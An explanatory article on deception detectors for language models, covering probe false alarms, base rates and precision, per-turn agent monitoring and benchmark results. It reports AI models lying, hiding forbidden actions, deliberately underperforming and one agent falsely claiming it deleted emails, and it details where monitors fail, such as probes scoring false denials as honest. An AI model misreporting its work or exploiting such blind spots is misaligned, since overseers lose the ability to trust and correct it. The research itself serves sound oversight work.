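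Levy (2024), in *Is this lie detector really just a lie detector?*, set out to find honest replies that a probe would flag. Levy trained a probe on Mistral-7B, a small open model, using the same kind of honest and dishonest instructions, and then gave the model a wide range of requests. The probe distinguished facts from lies well, but it also reacted to many replies that deceived nobody:

| Set off the probe | Did not, or did so much less |
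|---|---|
| Fictional stories | Factual histories |
| A correct program that prints "do as i say" ten times | A correct program that prints "hello world" ten times |
| A subtraction problem about 10 "qubiots", a made-up word | The same problem about 10 dollars |
| "I don't have personal preferences" | Most expressions of opinion |
| "No", in answer to "Do you like dogs?" | "Yes", in answer to the same question |

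The stories are the easiest to explain, since fiction and lies both involve making things up. That explanation doesn't cover correct programs, which contain nothing made up. Levy suggested that the probe was responding to anything the model did other than recalling a fact, which includes much of what people use language models for.

The table also contains the closest available evidence on refusals and hedged replies. The probe reacted fairly consistently to answers that decline a question, such as "I don't have personal preferences". It also reacted to a noncommittal answer about whether to save or spend money. There is even less evidence on terse replies, with little beyond the one-word answers about dogs. They may cause trouble because when a reply is a single word, a probe that averages its scores over the reply has no lower scores to offset a high one. But Levy used small sets of prompts,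 with only 20 requests for fiction, and did not measure false positive rates at a fixed threshold. The results therefore identify the kinds of reply that need testing, but not how often a current detector would flag them.

Levy then tried to repair the probe by adding pairs of fictional passages and lies to the training data, with the fiction labelled as honest. This reduced false alarms on fiction but not on reasoning problems. The repair also lacked the safeguard that Pangram's developers used, because Levy added no lies written as stories to match the honest fiction, so the repaired probe might have missed such lies.

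The false alarm on "no" had a precedent. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) tested an early kind of probe trained to separate true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt it on LLaMA 30b, an open model from Meta, using activations from three layers. The probes classified 81–83% of scientific statements correctly, but only 37–41% of negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored 50%.

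Accuracy that far below chance means the probes had learned something that correlates with truth in affirmative statements and with falsehood in negated ones. A probe that recognised familiar combinations of words would do this. It would label "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" true, because "earth", "orbit" and "sun" often appear together, and label "The earth doesn't orbit the moon" false, although it is true. Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements about companies to the training data, but accuracy on the negated scientific statements rose only to 53–60%.

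*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares truth probes built by Marks and Tegmark in 2023 with a classifier that has access only to the words, to isolate the role of wording. Both were trained on statements that one number is larger than another, then tested on statements that one number is smaller than another. The wording classifier got every answer wrong. The probe on a 13-billion-parameter model got 7% right, and the one on a 70-billion-parameter model got 55%. When the training data included both "larger" and "smaller" statements, the probes on both models scored 97% on an unrelated task, judging Spanish translations, where the wording classifier scored 49%. Opposite statements in the training data made wording useless as a shortcut, much as matched topics do for text detectors.

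Later work largely solved the problem for simple statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found one direction in a model's activations that tracks truth in general and another that reverses when a statement contains a negation. A classifier that used the general direction reached 94% accuracy on simple statements. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that models' truth directions range in generality from those that apply everywhere to those that apply to a single subject. If so, a probe's errors depend on which of these directions it learns from its training data.

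### When disobedience looks like dishonesty

A probe trained with Apollo's method could learn a different shortcut, because the honest and dishonest examples differ only in the instruction. The method drops the last five tokens, so the probe may learn from a fragment such as "The blue whale is the", which contains no lie.

Researchers who label examples by the instruction are assuming that the model lied when told to and was honest otherwise. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often that label is right when both instructions are equally common:

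$$\text{agreement} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right],$$

where each $d$ is the rate at which the model lies under that instruction. If it lies 5% of the time when told to be honest and 85% of the time when told to deceive, the instruction matches the behaviour in 90% of cases. If the model always obeys, the two match perfectly, and nothing in the data can show whether a probe has learned to detect lying or to detect an instruction to lie.

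The same paper describes a way to separate them. The researchers inserted replies that made no claim about the fact in question, so the replies could not be lies. Probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions still distinguished between the two. A high AUROC on this kind of data is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects lies.

Such a probe can rate an honest reply as dishonest if the reply goes against the model's instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues built a test in which the correct answer always broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer always followed it. For example, the model had to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the two candidate answers were "(13)" and "[11]". Their rebuilt version of Apollo's probe had an AUROC of 0.17, which means that it rated the correct answer as more dishonest than the wrong one in 83% of comparisons. Nearly all the other earlier probes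 also scored below 0.5.

One of them had far more training data than the rest, about 130,000 replies, arranged so that the honest and dishonest replies to each prompt shared the same context. It scored 0.03 on this test. The extra data did not help, probably because the honest replies in it still tended to be obedient.

The researchers then trained a new probe on examples that broke the link. They combined simple factual statements with questions that came with an instruction to answer incorrectly. Each question appeared with both a correct and an incorrect answer, labelled by whether the answer was true. The new probe scored a perfect 1.0 on the formatting test, which is unsurprising because they designed the data to remove this confound. Its AUROC of 0.976 on a test with personas, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, is a better sign. In that test, the probe had to separate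 the model's usual answers from the persona's false ones when both followed the same persona prompt. The test counts a persona's false statements as lies, which not all researchers accept.

### What better training instructions can fix

If the instructions determine what a probe learns, changing them should change its mistakes. In *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. They kept Apollo's basic method but replaced the general instructions to be honest or deceptive with instruction pairs for 16 specific kinds of deception. For concealment, for example, they told the model either to be transparent about the basis for its claims or to leave out relevant context. They also wrote seven control pairs for non-deceptive behaviour such as joking and role-play, and 34 pairs that varied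 only the phrasing.

They first trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of instructions, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts for only 2.5%. They then compared the original instructions with the best targeted pair on each of ten test sets. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Test set | Original pair | Best targeted pair |
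|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of something false | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Writing disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating a lie about a known fact | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberately doing badly on a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about a known fact under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The researchers chose the best of 16 pairs for each test set by looking at the results on that same test set, so some of the improvement would come from luck alone. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a later version of the paper, a single probe for every kind of deception gained only 0.032. The average gain of 0.108 requires knowing in advance which kind of deception to expect. Cooney and colleagues also tried the more varied training data on 31 models, and the median balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. The effect differed widely between models. Accuracy rose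 from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B.

The probe with the original instructions often flagged harmless fiction, as Levy's had. It also flagged a truthful answer in a scenario involving the aircraft maker Boeing, where loyalty to the company called for a lie. A probe trained on the pair for overt lies, which contrasts stating the truth with stating its opposite, correctly did not flag that answer. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the original probe may flag the truth as deceptive when the model's role calls for a lie. This would also help explain the AUROC of 0.374 on lies told under pressure, and it fits the formatting test, in which honest but disobedient answers looked like lies.

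Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. But the probes could be detecting the instruction, or the model's readiness to follow it. Each fact appears under both instructions, so the facts can't help a probe separate the two classes, and the design almost guarantees that the instructions will matter more than the facts. The seven control probes' scores resembled one another more than they resembled the deception probes' scores. This supports the researchers' reading because it suggests that the deception probes weren't simply responding to role-play or jokes, but it doesn't establish that they were responding to intent.

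Questioning a model directly can produce false alarms that even a good probe can't prevent. Cooney and colleagues asked the standard version of Llama-3.3-70B, which nobody had trained to hide anything, three sets of yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and similar matters. Between 17% and 27% of its answers were false confessions. It answered yes when asked if it had a "hidden objective" but no when asked if it had a "secret objective", so its answers evidently depended on the wording.

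### Languages, dialects and users

Researchers now routinely compare text detectors' error rates across groups of writers. For deception detectors, the closest equivalent is a small experiment in Nyoma's *Rift* (2026). Nyoma trained a probe on English lies about capital cities and tested it on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. The AUROC was 1.0 in every language, both before and after Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match the length of the dishonest ones.

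That is encouraging, but the test was easy. It used one model with 1.5 billion parameters. The lies came from instructions to play a fictional character and the honest answers came from plain questions, so the probe could have learned to detect the role-play format. When Nyoma trained probes on role-play lies and tested them on lies from a bluffing game, or the reverse, the mean AUROC within a model was 0.873, so only part of the signal carries over to a new format.

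An AUROC also can't show whether honest replies in another language cause more false alarms. The probe might rank every Chinese lie above every honest Chinese answer and still give all the Chinese answers higher scores than the English ones. A threshold set on English chat would flag honest Chinese replies too often, even though the AUROC for Chinese would be 1. The invented example has the same problem, but with a change of scenario instead of language. Nyoma reports no false positive rates.

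Research on hallucinations, the false statements that models make by mistake, has covered more languages. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) describes tests of probes in French, Bangla and Amharic, and *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) covers text that mixes Hindi and English. Studies of human lying have also covered several languages, and *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) introduces matching datasets in English and German. Neither line of work measures false alarms about deception by a model. Natarajan and colleagues ran all their experiments in English.

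The personas a model adopts have received more attention than differences between its users. Von Klinski and colleagues tested 15 personas and found that characters from fictional worlds were consistently the hardest for their new probe. No published test seems to report how often a deception detector raises false alarms for users who write in different dialects, or for native and non-native speakers.

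Such differences are possible even though the detector judges the model's reply, because the model's activations depend on the whole conversation, including the user's words. In Levy's experiment, replacing "dollars" with an unfamiliar word made the probe flag a correct answer. Unusual grammar or vocabulary in a user's question could have a similar effect. Nobody knows whether it does in current detectors, but researchers could easily test this by putting the same questions to a model in several dialects and comparing how often a detector flags the honest answers.

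### Who bears a false alarm

A confound in the training data, which caused the errors that Liang and colleagues found in AI-text detectors, can also cause errors in deception detectors. The remedies look similar too, since von Klinski and colleagues improved their probe by breaking a correlation, as Pangram's developers did by matching texts. More training data also seems to help, as Hollinsworth and colleagues found that their probes were still improving at the largest training size they tried. On the largest Qwen model they tested, they compared one of these probes with a monitor based on the model Kimi K3, both at a 1% false positive rate. The probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after misconduct began. That 1% is still an average over all kinds of honest behaviour, so the rate could be higher for some kinds.

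False alarms from AI-text detectors and deception detectors differ more in their consequences than in their causes. A false alarm about an essay results in a wrongful accusation against its writer, but the harm from a false alarm about a model's reply depends on what the developer does with it. If the system blocks flagged replies instead of sending them to a reviewer, the people who asked the questions lose honest answers. Some will lose more than others if the detector reacts to fiction or to a particular language. For example, a novelist could lose more replies than an accountant and not know why.

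Wrongly flagged outputs are also harder to notice with deception detectors than with text detectors. A student who wrote their own essay knows that an accusation of using AI is false and can say so, and such complaints helped expose the faults of text detectors. A model's denial carries much less weight because a deceptive model would also deny deceiving, and the user may be unable to tell whether a blocked reply was honest.

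## What does an alarm mean when deception is rare?

In February 2026 Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI-text detector. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, the vice provost, Davis (2026), gave instructors several reasons, including the number of false positives the detector could produce. The university had run 148,547 pieces of student work through it in the autumn term of 2024. Turnitin puts its false positive rate at 1–2%, and even 1% of that total is about 1,485 pieces of work.

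This estimate treats all the submissions as human-written. Only human work can be falsely flagged, so if AI had written 20% of them, the expected number of false alarms would fall to about 1,188.

Davis also reports that 33% of the university's hearing cases about improper AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the detector's result was the only evidence. University policy doesn't let a detector's result support a case alone, so such a case fails whether or not the student used AI improperly. The 33% therefore doesn't measure how many of the accused students were innocent.

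An instructor can't tell from either number how likely it is that a flagged student used AI. This probability, the detector's precision, also depends on what share of students used AI.

### From error rates to precision

Let $b$ be the base rate, $T$ the true positive rate and $F$ the false positive rate. Out of $N$ cases, $bN$ are guilty, and the detector flags $bTN$ of them. The other $(1-b)N$ are innocent, and it flags $(1-b)FN$ of those. Dividing the correct alarms by all the alarms gives

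$$\text{precision} = \frac{bT}{bT + (1-b)F},$$

which is a form of Bayes' rule.

Suppose AI wrote 20% of the work at Washington State and the detector catches 80% of AI-written work with a false positive rate of 1%. It would then flag about 23,768 AI-written pieces and 1,188 human ones, so 95% of its flags would be correct. If AI wrote only 2% of the work, the same detector would flag 2,377 AI-written pieces and 1,456 human ones, and 62% of its flags would be correct.

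Now take a deception detector that catches 95% of deceptive responses and flags 1% of honest ones. Among a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive, it raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. Its precision is just under 1%. At other base rates the same detector does much better or much worse:

| Deceptive responses | Precision | False alarms per correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 0.01 |
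| 1 in 10 | 91% | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 11 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% | 105 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% | 1,053 |

An alarm from this detector is strong evidence in every row, because it multiplies the odds of deception by $T/F$, or 95. But if the odds start at 1 to 9,999, an alarm raises them only to about 1 to 105.

For half of all alarms to be correct, $bT$ must equal $(1-b)F$, so when deception is rare, $F$ must be roughly $bT$. If one response in 10,000 is deceptive and the detector catches 95% of those, it can flag only about one honest response in 10,500. With a 1% false positive rate, catching every deceptive response would raise precision only from 0.94% to 0.99%. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which is about fraud with faked voices and video, gives an example close to 50% precision. A defence that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 0.1%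 of legitimate interactions has a precision of 47.4% when one interaction in 1,000 is an attack.

A precision measured in one setting therefore can't be carried over to another. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) makes this point with a rule that looks for economic announcements in stock-market prices. One test applied the rule only to dates from the Federal Reserve's meeting calendar, all of which were real events. No false alarm was possible, so even a badly broken rule would have had perfect precision. The paper treats true and false positive rates as if they do carry over. That is too optimistic for deception detectors, because a probe's false positive rate on fiction can be very different from its rate on ordinary chat.

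Tests of deception detectors often use about as many deceptive cases as honest ones, which makes precision higher than it would be where deception is rare. In *Unknown Unknowns*, Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026) had language models judge outputs for ten kinds of "hidden intention", such as undisclosed advertising and emotional manipulation. Half of the outputs contained one. When GPT-4.1 knew which kind to look for, its precision on one of the ten was 82%, and it caught 99% of the cases. By the formula, its precision would be about 19% if only one output in 20 contained that hidden intention.

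The base rate can also change which judge is better. When the judges weren't told what kind of manipulation to expect, GPT-5.4 caught 73% of the outputs with planted manipulations and flagged 10% of the clean ones. The older model o3 caught 48% and flagged 3%. GPT-5.4's balanced accuracy is higher, at about 82% against 73%. But if one output in 100 contained a planted manipulation, about 14% of o3's alarms would be correct, compared with about 7% of GPT-5.4's. Srivastav and colleagues note that some flagged outputs contained a different manipulation from the one they had planted, so the actual false positive rates may be somewhat lower.

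### The same problem with polygraphs

This is an old problem in lie detection. The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviews the use of polygraphs, which record heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning, to screen staff at nuclear weapons laboratories and similar sites. In one of its examples, 10 of 10,000 employees are spies and the polygraph has an accuracy index of 0.90, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.90. The review committee thought this was better than polygraphs could achieve in practice.

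| Threshold | Spies caught | Loyal employees who fail | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch 80% of spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 | 4.9% |

With the stricter threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. Passing also provides almost no reassurance. Of the 9,959 people who pass, eight are spies, or 0.08%, compared with 0.1% of the staff before the test. The committee found that officials widely believed passing cleared an employee of suspicion, and warned that this belief could lead agencies to relax their other precautions.

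The same instrument's alarms are much more likely to be correct in a criminal investigation, where investigators already have reason to suspect the people they test. With an accuracy index of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of the liars, the National Research Council estimated that 81% of alarms would be correct if half of the suspects were guilty, and 0.4% if one person in 1,000 were. Across the values it tried, the base rate affected the ratio of false to correct alarms far more than the accuracy or the threshold did. The council concluded that polygraphs weren't accurate enough for agencies to rely on in screening employees, but thought they might deter some people from spying or prompt confessions.

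### Checking every turn of a long task

So far each case has had one check. An AI agent working through a task can take dozens of turns, and a monitor that scores each turn has dozens of chances to raise a false alarm. If the turns were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ honest turns would be

$$1 - (1-F)^n.$$

If a detector has a 1% chance of falsely flagging each honest turn, and its errors are independent, an honest run of 50 turns has a 39.5% chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping that chance to 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.02% per turn.

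But turns in the same run aren't independent. They share a user, a task and a subject, and the model's activations at each turn depend on everything before it. If a probe reacts to fiction, an agent helping to edit a crime novel could set it off repeatedly, while an agent filing invoices might never do so.

Suppose that 10% of honest runs involve a difficult subject of this kind, that each turn in those runs has a 10% chance of a false alarm, and that other runs have none. The average is still 1% per turn. Nearly every run on a difficult subject would contain a false alarm, so about 10% of honest runs would be affected instead of 39.5%. The total number of false alarms doesn't change, but they fall on fewer users. Several alarms in one run are also weaker evidence than they look, because a single innocent cause may explain them all.

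The results for the probes in *AgentDecept* depend heavily on whether one counts turns or runs. The researchers gave AI agents simulated tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and put them under pressure, for example with a notice from someone in authority or a corrupted file. The runs averaged 16 turns. The researchers then replayed transcripts from Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained the probes on that model's activations.

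The falsification probe was tested on only 37 falsified runs, along with 295 others. It caught 21 of the 37 (56.8%) at the 2% setting and 7 (18.9%) at the 1% setting. Those settings are false positive rates per neutral turn, but the researchers counted catches per run. If turns were independent, a rate of 2% per turn would produce a false alarm in about 28% of honest 16-turn runs.

If the researchers calculated the probe's AUROC over whole runs, as the counts suggest, it implies that the true share is much lower. At the 2% setting, the probe misses 43.2% of the falsified runs, and any honest run that sets it off must score higher than every run it misses. If a share $x$ of honest runs set it off, the honest run would score higher in at least $0.432x$ of all pairs of one honest and one falsified run. An AUROC of 0.979 means that this can happen in only 2.1% of pairs, so $x$ can be at most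 about 5%. The false alarms therefore seem to cluster in a few runs, unless the neutral turns that the researchers used to set the threshold were unusually prone to false alarms.

Running several detectors at once also creates more chances for a false alarm. *AgentDecept* includes a combined detector that raises an alarm when any of three probes, for falsification, concealment and evasive wording, crosses its threshold. At the 2% setting, it caught 14 of 39 deceptive runs, a smaller share than the falsification probe caught alone, possibly because each probe needed a stricter threshold to keep total false alarms at 2%.

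### How rare is deception?

Machine-written text is common in many of the places where people look for it. The 2026 study of admissions essays that tested Pangram and GPTZero found that AI-written essays were widespread, so most alarms from a good detector there will be correct. But the rate of strategic deception by AI models in everyday use is unknown and may be very low.

The published figures differ mainly in what they count. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a monitor that read the chain of thought in conversations representative of real use. It flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from a near-final version of GPT-5's reasoning model. Some of this was minor, including a category in which the model decided not to cite sources when its instructions required citations, often when there were no relevant sources to cite.

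Narrower categories are rarer. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to study 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including lying about the use of tools. They measured how common each kind was, using another model as the grader. In one kind, "calculator hacking", the model calls a search tool superficially, as if it were a calculator. This occurred in 35.2 of every 100,000 turns by GPT-5.4, or about one in 2,800.

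Reported rates are lower still for behaviour closer to strategic deception. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that, in internal testing, early versions of the model took actions they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. Anthropic reported finding no long-running strategic deception when it monitored a later model, Mythos 5.1.

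These rates include only what the monitoring caught, so they can't rule out deception that was good enough to escape it. A sample can also miss a rare behaviour by chance. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) calculates that a sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of containing at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of conversations. A much rarer behaviour could easily be absent from a sample of that size.

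The base rate of deception also varies by model and task. When *AgentDecept* put models under pressure, the automated judge found deception in 114 of 459 runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 7 of 405 by GPT-6 Astra and none of 472 by Claude Opus 5. A detector that caught 57% of deceptive runs and flagged 5% of honest ones on every model would have a precision of 79% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 17% for GPT-6 Astra. Every alarm about Claude Opus 5 would be false.

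A developer can therefore improve precision by checking only the situations in which deception is most likely. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends limiting fraud checks to high-value decisions, such as large transfers, which can raise the base rate. But the situations where deception would do the most damage aren't always those where it is most likely. The National Research Council discussed a proposal to give polygraph tests only to the FBI staff who could pose the greatest risk to national security. It noted that testing fewer people would reduce the number of false alarms but wouldn't make any alarm more likely to be correct.

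### Estimating a rare behaviour from flags

If nobody knows the base rate, an obvious approach is to run a detector on a large sample and count the alarms. But the share of responses that it flags includes false alarms and leaves out misses. Writing $r$ for that share, $r = bT + (1-b)F$. Solving for the base rate gives

$$b = \frac{r - F}{T - F}.$$

This correction works well for common behaviour. For rare behaviour it requires an extremely accurate value of $F$. Take the detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, and suppose again that one response in 10,000 is deceptive, which is 0.01%. The detector flags 1.0094% of responses. The estimate then depends on what the developer believes the false positive rate to be:

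| Assumed FPR | Estimated share of deceptive responses |
|---|---|
| 0.90% | 0.116% |
| 0.99% | 0.021% |
| 1.00% | 0.010% |
| 1.01% | Below zero |

Assuming a false positive rate of 0.99% instead of 1% doubles the estimated rate of deception, and assuming 1.01% makes it negative. To tell 0.99% from 1.01%, a developer would need a very large set of responses that are known to be honest and resemble the sample.

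OpenAI's GPT-5 figures have the same difficulty. OpenAI tested the monitor on an internal set of deceptive and honest conversations and estimated a precision of 81% and a true positive rate of 84%. It didn't publish the share of deceptive conversations in that set, and without this share nobody can work out the false positive rate. Here are the results for three possible shares, assuming that the monitor's error rates were the same in real use:

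| Deceptive share of the internal set | Implied FPR | Corrected rate, o3 | Corrected rate, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 3.2% | Below zero |

If half of the internal set was deceptive, as is common in such tests, the false positive rate on it would be almost 20%. That can't have been the rate in real use, where the monitor flagged only 2.1% of GPT-5's responses in total. Either the internal set contained few deceptive conversations or its honest ones were unusually difficult to classify.

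The comparison between the two models is much more reliable. If the monitor had the same error rates on both, subtracting one estimate from the other cancels $F$ from the numerator, and deception falls by 3.2 to 3.3 percentage points from o3 to GPT-5 in every row.

The formula also gives a reason for optimism about false positive rates. As long as a detector flags guilty cases more often than innocent ones, its false positive rate can't exceed the share of all cases it flags. Williams and colleagues caution that their graders may be imperfect, but the grader for calculator hacking flagged only 0.035% of GPT-5.4's turns, so apart from sampling error, it can't have wrongly flagged more than that share of the innocent ones. A model judge looking for one specific behaviour in ordinary conversations can therefore have a false positive rate far below 1%. This doesn't show how well a judge would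 detect something vaguer, such as strategic deception. And if calculator hacking occurs in far fewer than 0.035% of turns, most of those flags could still be false.

### When low precision is acceptable

A precision of 1% can be acceptable if an alarm only prompts a closer look, though it would be disastrous if every alarm led to an accusation. Suppose a reviewer takes five minutes to check a response, and one response in 10,000 is deceptive. Reading responses at random, the reviewer would spend about 833 hours for each deceptive one found. Reading only the responses flagged by the detector with a 95% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate, the reviewer would need about nine hours. The detector makes the search 94 times faster, even though 99% of its alarms are false.

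In general, checking an alarm is worthwhile if the precision multiplied by the value of catching a real case exceeds the cost of the check. The National Research Council accepted a version of this argument, saying that a low threshold makes sense when false alarms have minor consequences. It added that doctors sometimes use imperfect tests to screen for conditions that are rare among the people tested. In those cases, however, either the test is much more accurate than a polygraph or those who test positive can be given a better, more expensive test.

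Running a second test on the flagged responses can help a great deal. If it catches 90% of deceptive responses and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, it would confirm about 86 of the 95 correct alarms and 100 of the 9,999 false ones, raising precision from 1% to 46%. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated errors. If both wrongly flag fiction, the second will repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

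The harm a false alarm does also depends on how the developer uses the detector. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) describes two ways to use a lie detector while training a model. In the first, a suspicious response goes to a more careful and more expensive labeller, so a false alarm leads to one unnecessary check. In the second, the response receives the same negative reward as a detected lie, so a false alarm punishes the model for an honest answer and distorts the data it learns from.

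For some kinds of deception, a better way to check already exists. In one *AgentDecept* run, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email queries and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Anyone with the execution log can check that claim in a minute. A log helps much less when someone suspects a model of deliberately doing badly on a test, because deliberate and honest mistakes can look the same in the log.

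There was no better test to check a polygraph alarm, and alarms could go unresolved for years. The National Research Council cites an official inquiry that found the CIA at one point had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases. The officers concerned were in effect suspended, some for years.

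## Do test scores hold on new material?

The precision formula takes a detector's true and false positive rates as given. In practice a developer measures those rates on one set of cases, and other people then use the detector on different material, such as another website, another model or another kind of lie. Two things can go wrong. All the scores may shift up or down, so that the detector still ranks guilty cases above innocent ones but the old threshold is in the wrong place. Or the ranking itself may break down, in which case the AUROC falls. These invented scores are for a detector with a threshold of 0.5:

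| Material | Innocent cases score | Guilty cases score | AUROC | Result at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | No errors |
| New, scores shifted up | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 | Flags everything |
| New, scores shifted down | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | Flags nothing |
| New, ranking reversed | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | Flags only the innocent |

If the scores have only shifted, the developer can move the threshold, but this requires some cases from the new material that are known to be innocent. If the ranking is reversed, no threshold helps. Swapping the detector's verdicts would work, but the developer would need labelled cases from the new material to know to do that.

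### Old web pages reveal a misplaced threshold

Researchers can easily find this kind of error in text detectors by testing them on writing from before ChatGPT. Visokay, Pan and colleagues did this in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), while estimating how much of the web is AI-written. They scored 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, mainly with an open model from Pangram, separate from the company's commercial detector.

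For English, they set the threshold so that the open model flagged 1% of the human texts in a benchmark. They then looked at its flags in 30 snapshots of the web from before January 2022. Those pages predate ChatGPT by almost a year or more, so nearly every flag must be a false alarm. The model flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of bilingual pages, which contain English and at least one other language.

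The researchers regard these rates as overstated, because earlier models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3 had already written a little of the web by then, and correctly flagging one of their pages would count as an error. But the overstatement is probably small. The researchers also ran the commercial detector, Pangram 4, on a random sample of 20,100 old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that the open model had flagged. On RAID, a public benchmark, Pangram 4 missed only 4% of the AI-written texts that the open model caught, so if many of the 1,593 pages had been machine-written, it should have flagged most of those.

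The open model's false alarms clustered on particular websites, which suggests that site templates triggered them rather than the writing. Benchmark texts contain little of the repeated material that fills many web pages, so a threshold set on them does not account for it. The researchers also applied the English threshold to bilingual pages, which may partly explain the very high false-alarm rate on those pages.

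The open model's problem was mostly its threshold. Visokay and colleagues estimate that its true positive rate on English and bilingual pages exceeded its false positive rate by 58 to 97 percentage points, depending on the kind of page, so a flag was still good evidence that a page was AI-written. Because they knew roughly how many false alarms to expect from each kind of page, they could correct their estimate of how much of the web is AI-written.

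The second detector, a version of Binoculars, did much worse. It caught 72.7% of the fully AI-written English texts in RAID, but on web pages the estimated difference between its true and false positive rates was between −6 and +4 percentage points. Its flags were therefore almost no evidence of whether AI wrote a page. These differences were estimated with a statistical model because nobody has labelled which pages on the web are AI-written.

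Detectors can also miss more AI-written text when the material is new. The open model was nearly perfect on test texts from the collection it was trained on, but it caught only 72% of the fully AI-written English texts in RAID and 36.3% of the AI-written non-English texts in a multilingual benchmark. Pangram 4 caught 70.8% of those non-English texts, so a better detector could have caught many of the ones the open model missed.

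### Lies that no prompt asked for

Deception detectors often fail at ranking, too. In 2025, Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released Liars' Bench to test whether detectors work on many kinds of lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies written by four open models. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model consistently gives without pressure to lie.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, list the scores of the benchmark's main probe on six of the seven datasets. Like Apollo's, the probe learned from pairs of instructions. These are its AUROCs on Llama-3.3-70B:

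| Dataset | What the model lies about | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | Itself, for example whether it is human | 1.00 |
| Instructed deception | Facts about the world | 0.95 |
| Insider trading | Its reasons for a trade | 0.93 |
| Gender secret | Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.45 |
| Harm-pressure choice | The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.41 |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | Whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question | 0.12 |

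The seventh dataset uses models trained to answer falsely when a trigger appears in the prompt.

In the three datasets with high scores, the prompt encourages the model to lie. In the other three, the lie comes from the model's training, and the prompt doesn't ask for it. A probe that had learned to recognise instructions to lie would produce this pattern.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar split. Three of its five probes had a perfect AUROC on the kind of data they were trained on, in which honest and deceptive examples contain the same answer and differ only in the instruction. On a new dataset with the same structure, four of the five scored above 0.95. On a role-playing dataset, where the answers themselves differed, the best probe scored 0.706. Apollo's probe scored 0.964 on that kind of test, but on the much larger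 Llama-3.3-70B, so model size may also matter.

Kretschmar and colleagues tested other detectors on Liars' Bench, including a follow-up probe, which reads the activations at a filled-in denial, and a language model that judged the transcript. The judge did best overall, but it couldn't detect lies about hazardous knowledge because a transcript doesn't show what the model knows. Only a probe trained on the benchmark detected those lies.

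An AUROC of 0.12 is much worse than guessing, which may be because the probe scores denials as honest. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies in that dataset are denials, such as "I do not know the answer," compared with only 135 of the 2,000 honest replies. A detector that treated every denial as honest and every other reply as deceptive would have an AUROC of 0.084, close to the probe's score.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* compared five kinds of probe, and all did about as badly on the same type of lie, with AUROCs of 0.12 to 0.19 on a Mistral model. The paper suggests that a model represents a fabrication and a false denial of knowledge in opposite ways. That may be true, but a preference for denials would also explain the result.

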